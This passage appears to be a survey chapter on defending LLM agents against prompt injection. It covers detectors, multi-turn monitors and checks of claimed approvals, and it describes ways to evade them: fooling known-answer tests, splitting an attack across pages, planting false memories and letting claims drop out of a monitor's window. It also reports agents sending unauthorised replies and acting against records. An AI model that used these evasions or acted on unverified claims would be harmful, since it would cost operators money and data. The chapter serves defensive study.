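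An ordinary model is an unreliable detector because it resists some injections and fails to repeat the secret string when given some harmless text. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the detection model to be easier to hijack. The procedure alternates between two steps. The first searches for injected text that would fool the agent's model while leaving the secret string in the detector's output. The second trains the detector to omit the string when given that text and to keep repeating it when given clean text.

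On seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, the detector had a false-positive rate close to zero and missed at most 7% of attacks of any kind. Known-answer detection without the extra training flagged up to 10% of clean texts on some tasks and missed up to 21% of computer-optimised attacks. However, *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, a later analysis of the scheme from 2025, shows that an attacker who knows about the test can write an injection that makes the model recognise the test and return the secret string.

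An attacker who makes a false claim needs no such trick. "A supervisor has approved this exception" does not ask the detection model to do anything, so the model still repeats the string as instructed, and the text passes whether or not a supervisor approved anything. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, point out this consequence for criminal investigations, where a suspect can leave false statements on a device that a model will later examine. Even if the detector flagged such a statement, the flag would not show whether the statement was true.

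Liu and colleagues acknowledge a closely related limit. Their detector is less effective when the attacker wants the model to keep doing its original task but reach a different answer, because the attacker can then change the data without adding an instruction. The refund case is an example, since the agent's task is to decide on a refund and the customer changes only the facts it uses to decide.

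### When the only fault is that the text is false

Karunanidhi tested the four-stage filter on claims of this kind. For each of 120 questions about a user's past conversations, a model invented a wrong answer, such as 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20, and wrote three short exchanges that stated it as fact. The filter refused none of the 360 false exchanges, but it refused 109 of about 124,000 genuine ones because they contained text that looked like passwords.

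The false exchanges made up 1.2% of the memory, yet the share of questions answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. The test measured recall and didn't involve actions such as refunds, but an agent that acts on its memory would rely on the same false facts.

Training a detector to find instructions may make it worse at flagging false facts. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a detector that looks for instructions that conflict with the user's request. Before training, the underlying model flagged 14.3% of passages that contained only a false fact. After training, it flagged 0.7%.

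The limit is partly logical. If an honest customer and a dishonest one send the same sentence about an approved exception, a detector that reads only that sentence must give both the same score. On such pairs, its true-positive rate equals its false-positive rate at every threshold, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, and a larger model or more training data would not change this.

OpenAI makes the practical version of this argument, comparing filtering with lie detection. It says that filters do not usually catch fully developed attacks, though it gives no figures. It recommends assuming that some manipulation will succeed and limiting the damage, as a shop does when it caps the refunds any one employee can give.

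Filters may still catch some attacks, because real attackers do not always say as little as the dishonest customer in the example. They may invent more detail than an honest person would, or insist on their authority, and a classifier could learn to detect these habits. The attack email that OpenAI published contained instructions and claimed authorisation, which gave a filter more signs to detect than a bare false claim would.

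An operator can also give the filter the missing context. A filter with access to the shop's list of approved exceptions could settle the refund claim in one lookup. This only works for claims that the operator has records about, and the detection then comes from the records rather than the message itself. The lookup is still worth running outside the agent, because a primed agent may skip it.

Even a detector that correctly identifies manipulative language may be a poor guide to its effect. The best evidence comes from a study of people, *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,035 participants asked a chatbot for everyday advice. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as selling something. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. GPT-4o then scored the conversations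 using prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation and persuasion.

Eight of the nine resulting measures did not correlate significantly with how far beliefs moved (coefficients between −0.049 and 0.039). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation in rank. Shen and colleagues note that the prompts may still be useful for identifying manipulative language, their original purpose. The result applies to human beliefs immediately after a conversation, and agents may respond differently.

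### Passing, marking or blocking

Input filters are most useful against attacks that resemble known ones. On a set of familiar jailbreak prompts, the larger Prompt Guard model missed 1% in the tests by Biswas but flagged 17% of the harmless prompts. ProtectAI-v2 missed 14% and flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts. Filters are also fast. In the comparison by Karunanidhi, fixed rules took tens of microseconds per text and small classifiers about 200 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. An operator can therefore run the rules on everything and save slower checks for text from untrusted channels. A filter that blocks an attack also prevents the harm, whereas a monitor that reads the trace may detect the attack only after the agent has paid the refund.

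Because a filter can block legitimate text by mistake, an operator may prefer to mark doubtful text and let the agent read it. A technique called spotlighting labels or transforms untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from its instructions. According to Breitinger and colleagues, its developers, Hines and colleagues (2024), reported that it cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%, but warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it. The marks are meant to keep the model from obeying the text, but they do not help it decide whether to believe the text. The agent has to believe some of it, because it could not process a return if it ignored every fact from a customer.

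Software can also give untrusted text less weight. The memory system tested by Karunanidhi ranks stored items partly by their similarity to the question and partly by trust. Trusted items have a trust value of 0.7 and untrusted ones 0. If the weights on similarity and trust are *w*ₛ and *w*ₜ, an untrusted item outranks a trusted one, other things being equal, when its advantage in similarity exceeds

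0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ.

With the original weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, this margin was 0.175. The false exchanges reused the wording of the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32. This exceeded the margin, so the defence made no significant difference. Changing the weights to 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust raised the margin to 0.544, and accuracy recovered from 30% to 47.5%.

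Karunanidhi then tested the new weights on a memory that had no false exchanges but whose true answers had arrived through an untrusted channel. Accuracy fell from 86% to 4%, because the ranking excluded every item containing the answers. Karunanidhi proposes, but does not test, a cap on the share of untrusted items, which might avoid both failures. The refund agent would fail in the same way if it disregarded real exceptions because customers had mentioned them.

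Checking texts one at a time can also miss an attack spread across several of them, however well each text is scored. Chang and colleagues describe an attack in which one web page tells a coding agent to start a local server for its files and visit a second page, which then tells it to make the server public. Each page asks for something a developer might want, and the leak becomes apparent only when a detector checks both pages together. A customer who spreads a false exception over several friendly messages can evade detection in the same way, unless the detector keeps track of the conversation.

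## Following a whole conversation

If a single-message filter raises an alert at 0.5 and a customer's messages all score between 0.2 and 0.4, the filter passes every one of them, however many there are. A stateful detector can add such weak signals together.

### Adding up weak signals

The simplest stateful detector keeps one number, a running total that fades:

*r*(*t*) = 0.8 *r*(*t* − 1) + *s*(*t*).

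Here *s*(*t*) is the suspicion score of turn *t*, and the total starts at zero. On every turn the detector subtracts a fifth of the old total and adds the new score. The table applies this to two invented conversations that get the same scores, one with a pushier version of the dishonest customer and the other with a branch manager arranging a refund that head office really has approved.

| Turn | Dishonest customer | Branch manager | Score *s* | Total *r* |
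|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thanks the agent for past help | Asks how refund exceptions work | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Mentions an agreed exception | Mentions an agreed exception | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 3 | Says which order it covers | Says which order it covers | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Treats the exception as settled | Asks the agent to note the exception | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 5 | Demands the refund | Asks for payment today | 0.40 | 1.11 |

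With a threshold of 1.0, the detector raises an alert at turn five, although no message scored above 0.40. It also raises an alert for the manager, whose scores are identical, so changing the threshold would not separate the two. Telling them apart would require either a fact from outside the conversation or a better way of scoring turns.

With this fading, if every turn scores *s*, the total climbs towards 5*s*, so any conversation that keeps scoring above 0.20 will eventually raise an alert. At 0.25 per turn, this happens on turn eight. Long conversations about sensitive work can therefore trigger alerts just because they are long. An attacker can avoid an alert by putting one harmless message that scores zero between each suspicious message and the next, which keeps the total from rising above 0.86. Slower fading makes this harder but causes more alerts on long legitimate conversations.

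### How history can clear a conversation

Earlier messages can also make a suspicious one look innocent. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, measured this by running a detector twice over the same conversations, once with only the user's current message at each turn and once with all the user's messages so far. The detector converts text into a list of numbers and checks whether the list is closer to typical harmful examples or typical benign ones. A conversation counted as flagged if the detector flagged the input at any turn.

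Adding the conversation history to the current message cut the false-positive rate from 51% to 22%, or from 168 false alarms to 72 on the 328 benign conversations in the test set. The share of attacks missed also fell, from 6.3% to 4.2%. About half of the benign conversations contained harmful or toxic words used for a harmless purpose, and such words are easier to judge alongside the messages that explain them.

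Some of the gain may come from the set-up, because Qiu and Li chose the detector's threshold on complete prompts, and a growing history resembles a complete prompt more than an isolated fragment does. The attacks were word-substitution ciphers with their instructions spread over several turns, so the test did not cover persuasion. History did not help a conventional classifier that used the same numbers, because it flagged every conversation in both runs.

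### Learning what to remember

The running total keeps 80% of its old value whatever the customer writes. A recurrent neural network can learn how much to keep. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, describe a detector of this kind from Highflame, the company they work for. It first converts each user message into 1,024 numbers with a small language model. It then updates a stored state *h*:

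*h*(*t*) = (1 − *z*(*t*)) *h*(*t* − 1) + *z*(*t*) *g*(*t*).

Here *g*(*t*) is a proposed new state, calculated from the message and the old state, and *z*(*t*) sets how much of the old state to replace. The network calculates a new *z* for each message and each of the 2,048 numbers in the state, so it could learn to retain information about an early claim through several turns of small talk. A final classifier uses both the state and the current message, so a single blatant message can raise an alert without any history.

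In a test on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 benign conversations, DeepContext caught 83% of the attacks, and 86% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply about 28 false alarms, or 3.5% of the benign conversations. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the first two percentages, was 0.84. The best of the nine other detectors tested scored 0.67.

Simply giving a detector more of the conversation did not have the same effect. Llama Guard 4, a language model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, scored 0.51 when it read the last five turns and 0.42 when it read everything. Three other language models used as detectors did no better with the full conversation than with the last five turns. Albrethsen and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which a long harmless opening makes the suspicious part a small share of the text.

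Their test may favour DeepContext because the attacks had a median of seven turns and the benign conversations a median of four, so a detector could gain something by counting turns. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) reports an extreme case. In one public dataset, every gradual attack had three user turns and every comparison conversation had one, so turn count alone gave an AUROC of 1.0. The lengths in the DeepContext test overlap, so counting turns would help much less there, but Albrethsen and colleagues do not report results for conversations of equal length.

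They report that some of the false positives came from complicated function calls, which the detector seems to have confused with malicious code. That is a bad sign for using the detector with agents, since calling functions is most of what an agent does.

### Comparing every turn with every other

An attention-based detector can refer back to any earlier part of a conversation, whereas a recurrent network retains only a summary made before the later messages arrived. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes an attention-based design with two levels. The first level processes each message separately and produces a summary vector for the message and a vector for each token. The second compares the summaries, so it can detect, for example, a return to a request the model refused earlier.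 It can also use the individual tokens of any message.

The researchers, who work for the security vendor Zscaler, trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. The detector reached an F1 of 0.9394, compared with 0.8691 for Claude Opus 4.7 acting as a judge. They also removed parts of the detector to see what each contributed.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Benign conversations flagged |
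|---|---|---|
| Full design | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Compares summaries, cannot consult tokens | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Consults tokens, cannot compare summaries | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Averages the summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | 78.3% | 5.8% |

Averaging discards the order of the messages and can hide a few suspicious ones among many harmless ones. Detection was more than 16 percentage points lower with averaging than with the full design, although every version used the same kind of encoder to read individual messages. The full design also has many more adjustable parameters than averaging, so its ability to relate messages may not explain the whole difference. Still, this is the most direct evidence here that a detector needs to relate messages to one another in addition to reading each one well.

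The F1 of 0.94 applies to a test set in which 42% of conversations were attacks. If 1% were attacks, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give an F1 of about 0.39. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that matched training ones, but both sets draw on several of the same public collections and include some of the same synthetic attack types. The result is therefore weaker evidence about new kinds of attack.

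To limit computation, the detector keeps only the latest 24 messages and at most 256 tokens of each. If a customer and an agent take turns, the customer's thirteenth message pushes the first one out of the detector's input, though the first may well still be in the agent's context. An attacker can therefore make the claim early and wait for it to drop out. The token limit is just as much of a problem for agents, because a single document or tool result can run to thousands of tokens.

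### Tracking named changes

The previous two designs leave it to training to determine what counts as a warning sign. Mishra and colleagues define three signs in advance:

- Semantic drift is the distance between the conversation's opening and its current state. The software represents each as a vector and calculates one minus their cosine similarity, so 0 means no drift.
- Accumulated disclosure covers what the model has revealed about each person or organisation. More sensitive details count for more, and the value rises faster as a profile nears completion.
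- Softening refusals appear as a downward slope in how often the model refuses or hedges, usually over the last six turns.

The refund conversation might not change any of them. It concerns one order throughout, the agent reveals nothing sensitive, and the customer asks for the money only at the end, so the agent has no earlier refusals to soften. For agents, Mishra and colleagues suggest tracking growth in tool privileges and in the range of data accessed, but they did not test this.

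Their benchmark pairs eight-turn attacks with benign conversations of the same length and on similar topics, so a detector cannot identify attacks by counting turns. On 240 test conversations, a weighted sum of the three signals had an AUROC of only 0.598. At a threshold chosen to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged two-thirds of the benign conversations. A small recurrent network given the three signals and a few other features, such as reply length, had an AUROC of 0.993.

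Mishra and colleagues suspected that the network had memorised the benchmark's stock phrases, so they had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the templates, then repeated the experiment. The network's AUROC fell to 0.829. A variant trained to ignore which type of attack it was processing scored 0.919 both before and after the paraphrasing.

A larger version of the benchmark adds persona priming, in which the user gradually draws the model into playing an unrestricted character and then makes a harmful request within the role. The benign counterpart sets up the same kind of character for ordinary creative writing. The weighted sum scored 0.268 on this attack type, so it usually ranked the benign conversation as more suspicious than the attack. Drift helps little here because an attacker who stays in character also stays on topic. The network scored 0.864 when trained on all five attack types and 0.745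 when trained without persona attacks.

Two other attack types show how badly a learned detector can fail on attacks it wasn't trained on. One splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions, and the other collects sensitive facts one at a time. When the researchers left each type out of training, the network's AUROC was 0.339 on the first and 0.418 on the second, both worse than chance. The headline results would not warn an operator that the detector might fail on a new kind of attack.

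Two general guard models, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, scored 1.000 on persona attacks without training on the benchmark. They probably recognised the harmful request at the end, and the refund conversation has no such request.

### False alarms on ordinary chats

Mishra and colleagues also ran their detectors on about 1,000 multi-turn chats from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations that users chose to share. They set each threshold aiming to catch 90% of attacks in a version of their benchmark. The table gives the share of ordinary chats that the detectors flagged.

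| Detector | Threshold from original benchmark | Threshold from paraphrased benchmark | Threshold from five-attack benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | – |
| Network | 0.116 or 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Network trained to ignore attack type | 0.000 or 0.600 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

Two cells each hold two values because the paper's text and table differ. The text gives 0.116 for the network and 0.000 for its variant, while the table gives 0.000 and 0.600. So the headline rates of 0.000, 0.116 and 0.200 leave out much worse results from the same experiments.

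The weighted sum's perfect record is probably meaningless, because its threshold may have been too high for it to reach. According to the paper, each detector had its own threshold, but the table lists the same two thresholds, 0.994 and 0.643, for both the weighted sum and the network.

The last column shows how much a small change in threshold can affect the false-positive rate. The variant's scores for ordinary chats reached about 0.49. A threshold of 0.476 flagged all of these chats, while 0.492 flagged none. Mishra and colleagues recommend 0.492, but they chose it using the same 1,000 chats on which they report the false-positive rate, so fresh chats would be a fairer test.

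They also report that the higher threshold caught 100% of benchmark attacks and the lower one 90%. These figures can't both be right for the same detector and the same attacks, because raising a threshold can't increase the number of attacks caught. The 90% may be the target they set rather than a measured rate.

Even the low false-positive rates come from an easy test, because the researchers filtered out chats containing unsafe keywords. This probably removed many of the legitimate conversations most likely to cause false alarms, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a fraud investigator asking how scams work. The remaining chats also came from the public rather than from customers dealing with an agent that can pay refunds.

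The thresholds transferred no better to real attacks. In a test with 750 attacks from a red-teaming dataset and 222 ordinary chats, each three user turns long, the network ranked conversations well, with an AUROC of 0.919. But at the threshold from the synthetic benchmark, it caught only 21% of the attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%.

### Written rules

When a recurrent network raises an alert, a reviewer cannot easily tell which messages caused it. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from rules that people can read. The software records which of 15 observable facts are true of each exchange, such as "the user states a harmful objective", "the user asks the model to continue" or "the reply effectively refuses". Ten rules then specify which combinations of facts are violations. Four rules apply to a single exchange and six to two exchanges in a row.

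The two-exchange rules have the form

**F**(*H* ∧ **X** *G*),

where **F** means "at some point" and **X** means "in the next exchange". In one rule, *H* is that the user states a harmful objective. *G* is that the user asks the model to continue and the reply provides substantive, specific help without refusing.

To check this rule, the monitor needs only three states. It waits in the first state until *H* occurs, then moves to the second for one exchange. If *G* occurs in that exchange, it moves to the third state and raises an alert. Otherwise it returns to the first state, unless *H* has occurred again, in which case it stays in the second. To link events further apart, the monitor uses those of the 15 facts that describe the history, for example that the user is referring to an objective from an earlier turn.

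Each alert lists the rule, the turns and the text that supplied the facts. Before reporting an alert, the software replays the match and discards the alert if the match cannot be reproduced. This check confirms that the recorded facts satisfy the rule, but the facts may be wrong or missing. They come from 52 hand-written text matchers and six more that link requests, so the system can miss new phrasing. Li and colleagues report that the system detected more jailbreaks than open guard models on multi-turn benchmarks while limiting false positives.

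Every one of the ten rules requires the model to have given harmful help, so none would react to a refund. However, an operator could write a rule that does:

**F**(*unconfirmed exception* ∧ *refund paid*).

The first fact would become true when anyone mentions an exception and stay true, however many harmless messages follow, until a lookup finds the exception in the shop's records. Unlike the running total, this rule separates the dishonest customer from the branch manager, provided the software looks up the manager's exception before payment. The rule would still stop an honest customer whose exception a supervisor forgot to record, and it would miss a claim that the text matchers failed to recognise.

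### A graded judgement

*TRACE*, by Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), relies on a language model's judgement instead of rules, which work for facts that someone thought of in advance, but it makes the model reach that judgement in fixed steps. Before each reply, the model lists which of eleven signs of manipulation it finds, such as claims of authority, building rapport and gradual escalation. It then writes a benign and an adversarial interpretation of what the user wants and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. Finally, it gives the conversation a risk score.

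| Score | Conversation so far | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benign request | Answer |
| 2 | Sensitive but benign request | Answer |
| 3 | Moving in a harmful direction | Answer with caution |
| 4 | Disguised harmful request | Decline |
| 5 | Openly harmful request | Decline |

The model has to argue for both interpretations, which is meant to stop it from settling on one too early. Otherwise, it might refuse just because the topic is sensitive or answer just because the tone is polite.

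Miah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to do this on conversations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had labelled. The training penalised a score one point too low twice as heavily as a score one point too high, so it favoured caution. To keep the model from refusing too much, they included benign conversations on sensitive topics.

Across seven multi-turn attack methods, attacks on the trained model succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 74.9% for the unprotected model and 31.4% for the best alternative defence. The trained model also complied with 93.3% of requests in tests for unnecessary refusal. Five of the seven attack methods were also used to generate training conversations, so only the other two test the model against unfamiliar attacks.

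These figures describe a model that both judges the conversation and answers it. They do not give the true-positive rate of the risk score, because an attack can also fail when the model scores it too low but still answers harmlessly. Of the designs in this section, TRACE comes closest to recognising the refund attack, because the customer builds rapport and claims that someone in authority has agreed. But the branch manager does much the same, and without the shop's records, either conversation could plausibly be an attack or a legitimate request.

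Another drawback of using one model for both jobs is that the agent relies on the text that primes it to judge whether it is being primed. A separate judge would not have taken part in the conversation, although it would still read the same claims.

### Priming that outlasts the session

The experiments on these designs all treat each conversation as self-contained, but an agent with stored memory can carry information from one conversation to the next. Suppose the dishonest customer goes through the first four turns of the earlier conversation on Monday and then leaves, and the agent saves a note that this customer has an approved exception. On Friday, the customer opens a new session and asks for the refund. The agent now gets the false claim from a note it wrote itself. The running total has restarted at zero, so a score of 0.40 raises no alert.

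If the detector had carried Monday's total of 0.88 into the new session, it would have reached 1.11 and raised the alert. But it would also carry the same suspicion of the branch manager into later sessions. The total would also fade to 0.09 after ten harmless messages, while the note with the false exception stayed in memory. If several customers share the agent's memory, the person who benefits from the note may not be the one who planted it, so a total attached to a customer's account would miss the connection.

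The detector therefore has to follow the claim rather than the level of suspicion. For each claim that could affect an important action, it needs to retain:

- the original message, with its date, sender and channel
- whether anyone has confirmed the claim, and in which record
- every note or summary that the agent wrote from it
- every action that relied on it.

A search for the customer's sentence might miss the agent's paraphrase of it, but a link made when the agent saved the note will still be there. The last item lets the operator trace earlier refunds once a claim turns out to be false.

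An operator could also save a recurrent network's state between sessions, since it is only a few thousand numbers. But those numbers mix together everything the network has kept from the conversation, so if a supervisor later confirms the exception, nobody can find and correct the part of the state that the claim affected. With a list of claims, the operator can change that claim's entry from unconfirmed to confirmed.

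Such a list grows with every conversation, so the detector also needs a way to remove old entries. Mishra and colleagues propose limiting their record of disclosures by keeping the highest-risk entries and those from recent turns, and phasing out older ones. They acknowledge that a short window can miss something mentioned at turn 5 and again at turn 45. Across sessions, the gap may be weeks. It is safer to keep each claim as long as any note that came from it remains in the agent's memory. If privacy rules require the operator to delete the original message sooner, the software can mark those notes as unconfirmed, so the agent must check the shop's records before it pays.

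## Telling manipulation from legitimate context

An employee emails an office agent that handles travel refunds, asking it to pay one and stating that "this request has been approved by the department head". Like the shop customer's claim of an agreed exception, this is useful information if true and manipulation if false. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) use this example in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* to argue that prompt injection is more than a problem of instructions hidden in data. The statement contains no instruction to detect, and showing that it caused the payment would not show that it was manipulation, because a real approval should also lead to payment.

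### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse such cases with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. The theory holds that whether someone may pass on information depends on the norms of the setting as well as on the information itself. A patient may share a diagnosis with a doctor, but the doctor breaks a norm by passing it to the patient's employer. The theory describes each flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the receiver, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition that permits the flow. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same parameters to an agent's actions.

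| Parameter | Meaning for an agent's action | The travel refund |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request | The employee, or someone using the employee's email account |
| Receiver | Who gets the result | The holder of the bank account that receives the money |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake | The employee who travelled and the department that pays |
| Information type | What action or transfer the sender wants | A payment of a certain amount for a certain trip |
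| Transmission principle | What authority permits the action | The department head must approve the refund first |

The sentence about approval concerns only the last row. Whether it is true or false, the email has the same sender and asks for the same payment to the same account. Other attacks falsify other rows, for example with a forged address or someone else's bank details. The breakdown therefore can't establish which claims are true, but it helps an operator choose what to check: mail records for the sender, payroll data for the bank account, and the approval system for the head's decision.

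An agent that has identified all five parameters correctly must still judge whether the action is legitimate. When a new practice conflicts with an established norm, Nissenbaum proposes weighing the interests of those affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. A manipulator can appeal to the same considerations, for instance by claiming that an important client will leave unless the agent confirms a meeting today. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian limited an automated attacker to arguments of this kind, it rarely succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded in 79.0% of cases against GPT-5.2. The 79.0% figure is probably too high for argument alone, because the attacker sometimes broke its rules and claimed that the user had already agreed.

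### The paired-email experiment

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of emails to test detectors and agents on claims of authority. The emails are addressed to an office assistant that can send replies, and the two in each pair differ in one clause. In one, the sender claims that a person or policy has already authorised the assistant to reply. In the neutral one, the sender makes an ordinary request or mentions that an automated reply would be fine.

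They first gave the emails, without any user request, to two of Meta's injection classifiers. Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59, so neither distinguished the versions well.

This shows that these two classifiers hardly react to claims of authority. It does not show that the text is too similar to separate, and a classifier trained on such pairs would probably learn to recognise the clause that makes the claim. But every claim of authority in the dataset is false, so a classifier could score perfectly by flagging all such claims. It would then also flag every email that reported a real approval.

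The researchers then gave the emails to two agents, one using Llama-3.3-70B and the other using SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection. In half of the cases, the user had asked only for something like a summary, so the agent should not have sent anything. In the other half, the user had asked the agent to reply.

| Replies sent | Summary only: neutral | Summary only: authority claim | Reply requested: neutral | Reply requested: authority claim |
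|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Llama sent replies in 54.0% of cases with the false claim of authority, only 4.2 percentage points more than without it. The claim therefore accounts for little of that rate. The agent's main failure was misjudging its delegation, meaning what the user had authorised it to do.

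Even the small gap is hard to interpret, because many neutral clauses invite a reply. Emails that did not mention a reply might have produced far fewer replies, in which case both kinds of clause had a large effect. Some of the replies counted as violations may also have followed from a reasonable reading of the agent's instructions, which told it to send directly, without asking the user, where "common communication norms" made sending appropriate. The prompt used to generate the emails describes a stricter assistant that does only what the user explicitly asks.

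SecAlign's higher rates suggest that training against familiar injections does not teach a model what its user has delegated. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in the same model. With three attempts per case, injections from a standard set with fixed aims succeeded 3.2% of the time, compared with 36.7% for injections that asked for a normal-looking answer with an error in it.

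### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions. The argument has four steps:

1. For some actions, there is a claim that would make the action appropriate if it were true.
2. An attacker can make the same claim when it is false.
3. If the agent cannot check the claim, it has the same information in both cases.
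4. It must therefore act with the same probability in both cases.

If an agent acts on an unverifiable approval with probability *p*, it carries out the attack with probability *p* when the approval is false and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − *p* when the approval is real. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. For example, an agent that pays on 10% of unverifiable approvals will pay one in ten false claims and refuse nine in ten real ones. A detector that reads only the sentence faces the same limit.

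The proof is sound, but it applies only where an indistinguishable pair exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that it doesn't show that such a pair exists in every deployment. They also claim, more broadly, that these pairs will become more common as agents gain autonomy, because attackers can invent endless contexts while each verification method covers only some of them.

An operator does not have to verify every story an attacker might tell. If the payment software releases a refund only when the approval system contains an approval for that trip and amount, an email cannot trigger a payment by itself, however inventive it is. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that the defender has to consider what actions untrusted text can authorize as well as whether a filter can block the text. Such a rule can also block legitimate refunds that its designers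 didn't anticipate, such as one approved by a deputy while the head is ill.

The theorem also concerns one action at a time. Paying the refund is right only if the approval is real, but asking the head to confirm is acceptable either way. An agent with such an option can avoid both errors, but with a delay.

### Checking the record

Suppose 100 emails claim the head's approval, and 90 of the claims are true. The approval system has records for 85 of the true claims and for none of the false ones.

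| How the agent decides | False claims paid, of 10 | Real approvals blocked, of 90 | Questions to the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe every claim | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject every claim | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Pay only if the system contains the approval | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Check the system, then ask the head about the rest | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The first two rows show the choice the theorem describes. A lookup removes most of the conflict. What remains depends on how complete the records are and, in the last row, on whether the head answers correctly.

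The record has to be one that neither the sender nor the agent can write to. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents often record their own approvals. A primed agent might log the false approval and then find its own entry when it checks.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also show how badly an agent can do without a lookup. For each of 150 scenarios, an automated attacker wrote up to 45 emails, revising them after each failure. The attacker got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised reply in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its most common method was to include an invented earlier message from the user, which the agent took for a real instruction. The agent had no tool for searching the user's sent mail to check whether that message existed. The result is strong evidence against relying on the model's judgement of an email, but we can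 infer little from it about an agent that can check.

Having a lookup doesn't guarantee that an agent uses it well. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested requests that included a claim a record could refute. In one task type, a user asks the agent to delete a folder and says that it is empty, but the folder's record shows one item. The 27 agents that acted reliably when such a claim was true went ahead 28% of the time on average when it was false, compared with 67% when the user made no claim. Stating the claim seems to have made agents compare it with the record.

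A claim about a different record had the opposite effect. In another type of task, the user asks the agent to cancel a named person's reservation, and the search results show one match but give a total of two. Eighteen agents cancelled in 65% of runs, and in 78% when the user added that there was only one reservation. The newest Claude and GPT models in the study never acted when the results indicated a second match. But when the results showed only the first match and gave no sign of another, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs. A refund agent could make the same mistake if it searched by name and found the employee's approval for an earlier trip.

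Software outside the agent can do the matching instead. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postal code to a simulated shop. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations. A stricter lookup returned an account only when given a matching street address. If the customer was truthful, agents could then no longer change the wrong account, and they still completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was no second customer. An impostor who knew the address would also pass, so the check can't replace proof of identity.

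### Checking who may make the claim

When no record shows whether a claim is true, software may still be able to check whether the speaker is entitled to make it. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) call this entitlement "standing" in *Standing, Not Truth*. They studied agents that choose between software packages after reading the publishers' descriptions. In the attack, one publisher falsely claims that a rival's package is no longer maintained. A publisher has standing to describe its own package but not to announce the status of a rival's, and the software can check this against the registry's record of who published each package.

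A language model extracts the claims from each description, and a fixed rule then compares the speaker with the subject of each claim. The check flagged 6 of 645 honest pairs of descriptions (0.9%). When the software intervened only on flagged descriptions, it stopped 130 of 131 successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. When each description was just labelled as its publisher's statement, the attack still worked in all 72 cases. The agent repeated the label but still relied on the claim.

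The check misses false claims that publishers make about their own packages. Its low false-positive rate also depends on the setting, because honest package descriptions seldom discuss a rival the agent is considering. In an office, however, honest employees routinely report their managers' decisions. The employee in the refund example lacks standing to declare the head's decision, but deleting all such reports would also remove real approvals. Here, the check can only mark the claim as unconfirmed and identify the head as the person to ask.

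### Asking a person

A question helps the agent only if the answer could show whether the claim is true. If the agent asks the employee whether the head approved the refund, a dishonest employee will say yes. In the simulated shop, the two newest models that Zhao and colleagues tested made 14 account changes after questioning whose account it was. Ten of these changes followed an answer that could not distinguish the two customers, and none followed an answer that could.

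Even the right person may approve actions too readily. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or rejected every action. Another wrote four rules in advance, each of which allowed a kind of action, required the agent to ask first, or prohibited it.

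People in the second group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the roughly 245 unrequested actions they faced, 148 went ahead, 133 of them with a person's approval. The group that decided on every action blocked 20 percentage points more, but roughly 40% still went ahead.

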